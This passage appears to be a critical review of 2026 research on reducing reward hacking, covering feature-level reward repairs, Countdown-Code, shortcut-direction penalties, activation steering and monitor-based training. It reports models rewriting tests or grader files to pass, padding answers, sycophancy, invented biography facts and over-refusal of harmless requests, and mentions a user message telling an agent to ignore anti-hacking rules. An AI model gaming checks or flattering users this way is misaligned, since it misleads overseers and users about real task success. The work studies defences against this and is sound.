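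| Method | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap | Longer and worse | Win rate, matched length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Tighter PPO clipping | 3.68 | 1.55 | 0.38 | 52.5% | 20.1% | 89.5% |
| Reward cap | 3.72 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 53.8% | 19.5% | 89.2% |
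| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean-reward optimisation | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty on flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constraint on flagged features | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Feature-guided distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

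Every feature-level defence beat every baseline on every measure, except that distillation refused 90.2% of harmful requests, just below InfoRM's 90.5%. The PPO-trained policy refused 23.4% of harmless requests, compared with 11.5% after distillation, 8.8% with the constraint and 8.2% with the penalty.

The rate of longer and worse responses can fall without the answers getting better. The reported rate of 0.42 could come from a PPO policy whose responses are longer in 70% of comparisons and worse in 60% of those. If a repair only shortened the responses, so that 25% were longer and 60% of those were still worse, the rate would fall to 0.15. Beigi and colleagues don't report average lengths, so the matched win rate, which rose by 13.5 to 21.8 points, is the better sign of quality here.

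The paper gives no length results for InfoRM because InfoRM "provides no length control mechanism", but the length of its answers can be measured without one.

### Gold reward gained for proxy reward given up

Beigi and colleagues say the penalty reduces the gap by 78%, but that percentage depends on where zero falls on the two reward models' scales. If every gold score were one point lower, the gap for the same policies would shrink from 2.86 to 1.41, a reduction of 51%. The absolute reduction would still be 1.45 points.

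The proxy reward, which is the gold reward plus the gap, was 5.38 for ordinary PPO and 4.79 for the penalty. The penalty therefore lowered the proxy reward by 0.59 and raised the gold reward by 0.86. The same calculation gives the other methods' gain in gold reward and loss in proxy reward. InfoRM isn't in this comparison because it trains the policy on a different reward model, and Beigi and colleagues don't say which model they used to calculate its gap.

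| Method | Proxy reward given up | Gold reward gained | Gain per point given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| Length penalty | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Clean-reward optimisation | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Penalty on flagged features | 0.59 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Constraint on flagged features | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| Feature-guided distillation | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.1 |

The repairs gave up about three times as much proxy reward as the KL penalty and gained a similar amount of gold reward per unit given up. Every baseline that restrained PPO also raised the gold reward, so the PPO policy had probably gone past the peak in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found in their experiments. A stronger KL penalty might then have gained more. Extending the KL result in a straight line to the feature-level penalty's proxy reward gives a gold reward of 4.37, almost the same as the feature-level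 penalty's 4.38. A KL penalty would probably fall short of 4.37 because the real curve should flatten near its peak, but Beigi and colleagues tested only one KL weight, 0.02, and one setting for each of the other restraints. A fair comparison would run each method at several strengths and plot gold reward against proxy reward or KL divergence.

Extra restraint explains the refusal results less well. The KL penalty lowered refusals of harmless requests by 5.2 points and of harmful ones by 1.6, so part of its effect was to make the policy refuse less overall. The penalty on flagged features lowered refusals of harmless requests by 15.2 points, while refusals of harmful ones rose by 1.4. The paper gives neither the number of test prompts nor a margin of error for these results, so the rise could be chance. With 500 harmful requests, a refusal rate near 90% would have a margin of error of about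 2.6 points either way. The 15.2-point fall is much too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size.

The penalty and the constraint differ by only 0.03 points in gold reward and 0.6 points in harmless refusals. Without repeated runs, these differences are no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Distillation's rank and its cost

In the text, Beigi and colleagues rank the penalty and the constraint about equal at the top, followed by clean-reward optimisation and then distillation. Distillation comes last among the repairs on five of the six measures, but its win rate of 71.8% is the highest in the table. They print the constraint's 68.5% in bold as the best win rate, so 71.8% may be a misprint. A win rate of 61.8% would fit both the ranking and the bold type, though this is a guess. If 71.8% is correct, distillation gave the best answers for their length, and they should have explained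 why.

They also report that distillation achieved about 80% of the penalty's gains over ordinary PPO. The figure was 79% for the reduction in the gap and 78% for the reduction in refusals of harmless requests, but only about 70% for the improvement in gold reward and the reduction in longer and worse responses.

The paper gives two different comparisons of the compute required. According to the main text, distillation takes half as much as the other repairs. The appendix lists 5–10 GPU-hours for distillation and 20–50 for each of the three repairs that use reinforcement learning, on a seven-billion-parameter model. By those figures, distillation takes between a tenth and a half as much compute, or about a fifth at the midpoints. It also needs less memory, peaking at 20–40 GB compared with 40–80 GB.

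Neither account clearly includes the work that all four repairs share. A developer first has to sample responses from two models, train the reward network and the sparse autoencoder, and label hacked examples. With 50,000 prompts and five responses to each, the reward reconstruction alone needs 250,000 responses. Beigi and colleagues don't report how many GPU-hours the shared work took. If it took 20, distillation would use about half as many GPU-hours as the other repairs, including that work, which would reconcile the two accounts.

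### The claim about capabilities

The abstract says the repairs keep capabilities "within 3% of the original model", but the paper has no results that test this. It gives MMLU and GSM8K scores only for policies trained on the full reconstructed reward, before anyone removed or penalised a feature. Those policies scored within 0.6 points of the original aligned models, which shows only that the reconstruction did little damage.

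The repairs may not be equally harmless. When Liu and colleagues removed hacking directions from reward models, one model's accuracy on mathematics fell by more than seven points. A policy trained against a flagged feature for numbered steps could also get worse at multi-step problems. Running MMLU and GSM8K on the four repaired policies would test for such losses and take little time compared with training them.

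### Controls that would isolate the features

The repairs had two advantages over the restraints on PPO. They started from a policy that had already completed RLHF, so the repaired policies received more training overall. They also used labelled examples of each hack. Beigi and colleagues don't say how they labelled the examples for the synthetic test, but if they used the gold model's scores, the repairs drew on some information from the measure later used to evaluate them.

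A few extra runs would show how much the features contribute. For the repairs that use reinforcement learning, the researchers could penalise the same number of randomly chosen features, or continue training on the full reconstructed reward. For distillation, they could fine-tune on the best of 16 responses, chosen by the full reward. If that raised the win rate nearly as much as feature-guided distillation did, most of the gain would come from selecting responses rather than from splitting the reward into clean and hacking parts.

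The table also has no row for the model before RLHF, so it doesn't show whether the penalty returned refusals of harmless requests to their original rate. If the original rate was 5%, the 8.2% measured with the penalty would be only a partial recovery, but if it was 15%, the penalty would have lowered refusals below where they started.

Each row probably describes three separate policies. The paper reports one set of flagged features for padding and another for over-refusal, so fixing padding may not reduce over-refusal. A developer who wants to fix both would have to combine the two sets, and the paper doesn't report a test of this.

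### Penalties and filtered data in Countdown-Code

Researchers can measure true quality much more reliably when a program can check the answer. On coding tasks, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares a KL penalty with a more targeted regulariser, PPR. Without either, the trained model exploited the grader in 49.8% of its responses under the system prompt used for training. A heavier KL penalty reduced hacking, but it kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the gains from reinforcement learning were lost. PPR reduced hacking and kept those gains. This supports the general argument for targeted defences, though PPR doesn't use reward features.

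*Countdown-Code* compares penalties with filtered training data. In its arithmetic game, the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and can cheat by editing either. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the solution is correct for the original problem.

The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the about 1.2% that passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. The same model had not learned to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning before that fine-tuning.

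When the cheating examples were removed before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero during the same reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any defence tested. Prompts that forbade cheating did much worse than filtering or penalties. They cut hacking quickly, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter prompt and was near 0.4 with the milder one, so a low hacking rate doesn't guarantee that a policy still solves the task.

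The size of a penalty determines when cheating still pays. A correct solution earns 1, a failed attempt earns 0 and a cheat earns $1-p$, where $p$ is the penalty. If the model has a chance $q$ of solving a problem honestly, an honest attempt is worth $q$ on average, so cheating pays better whenever

$$q < 1-p.$$

With a penalty of 0.25, the model does better by cheating on any problem it can solve less than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, the threshold falls to 25%, which fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. IR³'s penalty has a similar weakness on prompts where a good answer is hard to write, because a padded answer can keep enough clean reward to remain the model's best option.

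The filtering result is encouraging for feature-guided distillation, but the test was easier because the examples came from a stronger model, an exact check identified every cheat, and the student hadn't yet learned to hack. Feature-guided distillation starts from a policy that already hacks and uses an imperfect filter. If a small share of hacked examples gets through and the developer later resumes reinforcement learning on the same proxy, the hack could return, as it did here when 1.2% of the examples were hacked. Not every model is this sensitive, though, since an eight-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated after the same training.

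### Subtracting a penalty or scaling the reward

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a signal closer to IR³'s flagged features. They trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. Both models first tried and failed to rewrite the tests, then attempted honest solutions for a while, and returned to rewriting the tests when the honest solutions earned too little.

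To detect hacking, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of everyday sentences in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the differences in the model's activations between the two to get a shortcut direction, then scored each response by its position along that direction. The score separated hacked responses from others with an AUROC of 0.97, even though none of the sentences were about code.

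They then used the score during GRPO training. Let $z$ be how many standard deviations a response's shortcut score lies above the average for its group. If $z$ is positive, the two versions of the penalty change the reward $r$ to

$$r-\alpha z \qquad\text{or}\qquad r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big),$$

and both leave the reward alone if $z$ is negative. The table compares these versions at $\alpha=2$ with two other defences. Wu and Tang measured hacking with access to the tests and problem-solving without it.

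| Training | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama 3.2 3B | Problems solved, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty subtracted from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
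| Reward scaled down | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Scaling the reward worked best for both models. It recovered 77% of the problem-solving ability that Phi-4-mini had lost relative to training without the loophole, and 65% for Llama. In two larger Qwen models, it cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%, and both solved more problems than they did without a defence.

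Wu and Tang explain that subtraction takes away the same amount whatever a response earned, so a larger penalty increasingly lowers the scores of honest answers. The formulas suggest another reason. Suppose half of a group hacks and those responses score one standard deviation above average. Subtraction lowers a successful hack from 3.5 points to 1.5, which still beats the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. Scaling with $\alpha=2$ turns the 3.5 into −1.6, but with $\alpha=1$ it would leave 0.9, still more than the failed attempt gets. In the experiments, 84.0% of Phi-4-mini's responses were hacks at $\alpha=1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha=2$. The form of the penalty may therefore matter less than whether a successful hack still scores higher than an honest failure.

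Because $z$ is measured against the group, some responses score below average and keep their full reward even when every response in the group hacks. This may be one reason 15–25% of responses were still hacks at the end.

### Steering the model while it answers

Removing the shortcut direction during generation did poorly in Wu and Tang's experiment, but reinforcement learning was still rewarding the hack at the time. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, changed a model's activations without training it. They used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as a coding agent that could take up to 120 turns per task. In half of the test runs, the unit tests contained errors, so the agent could pass them only by hacking. The other half used the original problems to check whether the agent could still program.

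The researchers collected passages in which the agent decided to hack or explicitly declined to, and computed a direction $v$ that points from declining towards hacking. In the method they call capping, they change an activation $h$ only if it goes further than a threshold $\tau$ along this direction:

$$h \leftarrow h-\max\big(0,\ v^{\top}h-\tau\big)\,v.$$

They also tried adding a fixed amount of a direction to every activation, and trained some directions to make honest statements more likely. Each percentage below comes from 60 runs.

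| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Trained direction, capped at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Trained direction, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

The fall in hacking is clear, but 60 runs are too few to show whether steering affects programming ability. The 90% interval for the unsteered agent's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, which includes nearly all the other solve rates, so a real loss of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The 82% is also biased upward because it is the best result from 21 interventions on the same 30 tasks.

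Written rules in the prompt worked nearly as well as steering and are far simpler. But when a user message told the agent to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, most of the improvement disappeared. The researchers did not test the steered agent with the same message, so its resistance to such instructions is only an assumption.

Meek and colleagues then tested steering on 309 ordinary language prompts that invite reward hacking. The unsteered model hacked on 42% of them and gave broken or incoherent answers to 4%. The strongest steering, with a direction retrained for these prompts, lowered hacking to 6% but raised broken answers to 11%. Slightly weaker steering gave 12% hacked and 6% broken answers. Steering reduced helpfulness as well as hacking on these prompts, so a developer would have to choose how strongly to steer, just as with a KL penalty.

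### Task performance under monitored training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model while a monitor looked for hacked responses. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the Qwen model's activations. If it flagged a response, the training code lowered the reward or dropped the response. After training, the researchers closed the loophole that allowed hacking and measured how well the model did its task. They repeated every training run with ten random seeds, which makes their performance results more reliable than most.

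In coding, simple monitors gave disappointing results. Policies trained with a judge performed slightly better than before training, and those trained with a probe slightly worse. Both performed far worse than policies trained without the loophole. A more capable judge raised post-training performance from 12.7% to 19.4%. Easier training problems also helped. Even when runs ended in hacking, policies trained on the easy set performed about 4 points better than those trained on the hard set. Wu and Tang's models returned to hacking sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. Giving a policy problems it can solve may therefore be an easy addition to any of these defences.

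The medical chat test is closer to RLHF. A patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The policy earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The best judge lowered this sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of performance, and the best probe lowered it by 22.4 points with a loss of 1.2. Both brought sycophancy to the level of policies trained without the loophole.

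In the third test, the policy wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The best judge lowered hacking by 86.2 points, and the best probe lowered it by 9. Performance is the sum of scores for detail, correctness and quality. Invented details can raise part of that sum, so it is a weaker measure of helpfulness than agreement with a physician.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. This is compatible with their medical result, which matched a policy trained without the loophole. That standard is easier to meet than removing hacking completely, because the model was already sometimes sycophantic before training.

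### From checkable tasks to learned rewards

These experiments probably overstate how much helpfulness a defence can restore in ordinary chat. A model that rewrites its tests has not solved the problem, so stopping the hack can raise its solve rate from 1.2% to 12.0%. But a padded answer in chat usually contains the information the user wanted, so removing the padding may hardly change the share of questions answered correctly.

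Reward hacking is also much easier to detect in code. In *Countdown-Code*, comparing the files before and after is enough to identify a cheat, but no such comparison can show whether a warning in a medical answer is padding. IR³'s flagged features detect padding imperfectly, so a filter or penalty based on them will make mistakes that these coding experiments mostly avoided.

Wu and Tang's preference for scaling over subtraction doesn't carry over directly, because a learned reward has no natural zero. If a padded answer scores 3.6, halving its score to 1.8 penalises it. But if the reward model had put every score 5 points lower, the same answer would score −1.4, and halving would raise that to −0.7. A developer could measure each score from the average for its prompt, but halving would still help any hacked answer that scored below that average. Subtracting the hacking reward, as Beigi and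 colleagues do, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where zero is.

Medical chat is the test closest to a learned reward, as its reward gives partial credit for pleasing the user. The results suggest that a targeted defence can preserve most of the model's helpfulness when the monitor is good and the policy is able to produce honest answers. However, the researchers knew exactly how the reward favoured agreement, which developers training on a learned reward usually don't know.

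*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders directly to learned reward models. It uses the autoencoders' features to detect and correct unstable preferences without retraining the reward model. The researchers leave monitoring those features during policy training to future work, so their results don't yet show how the correction would affect hacking or the quality of a policy's answers.
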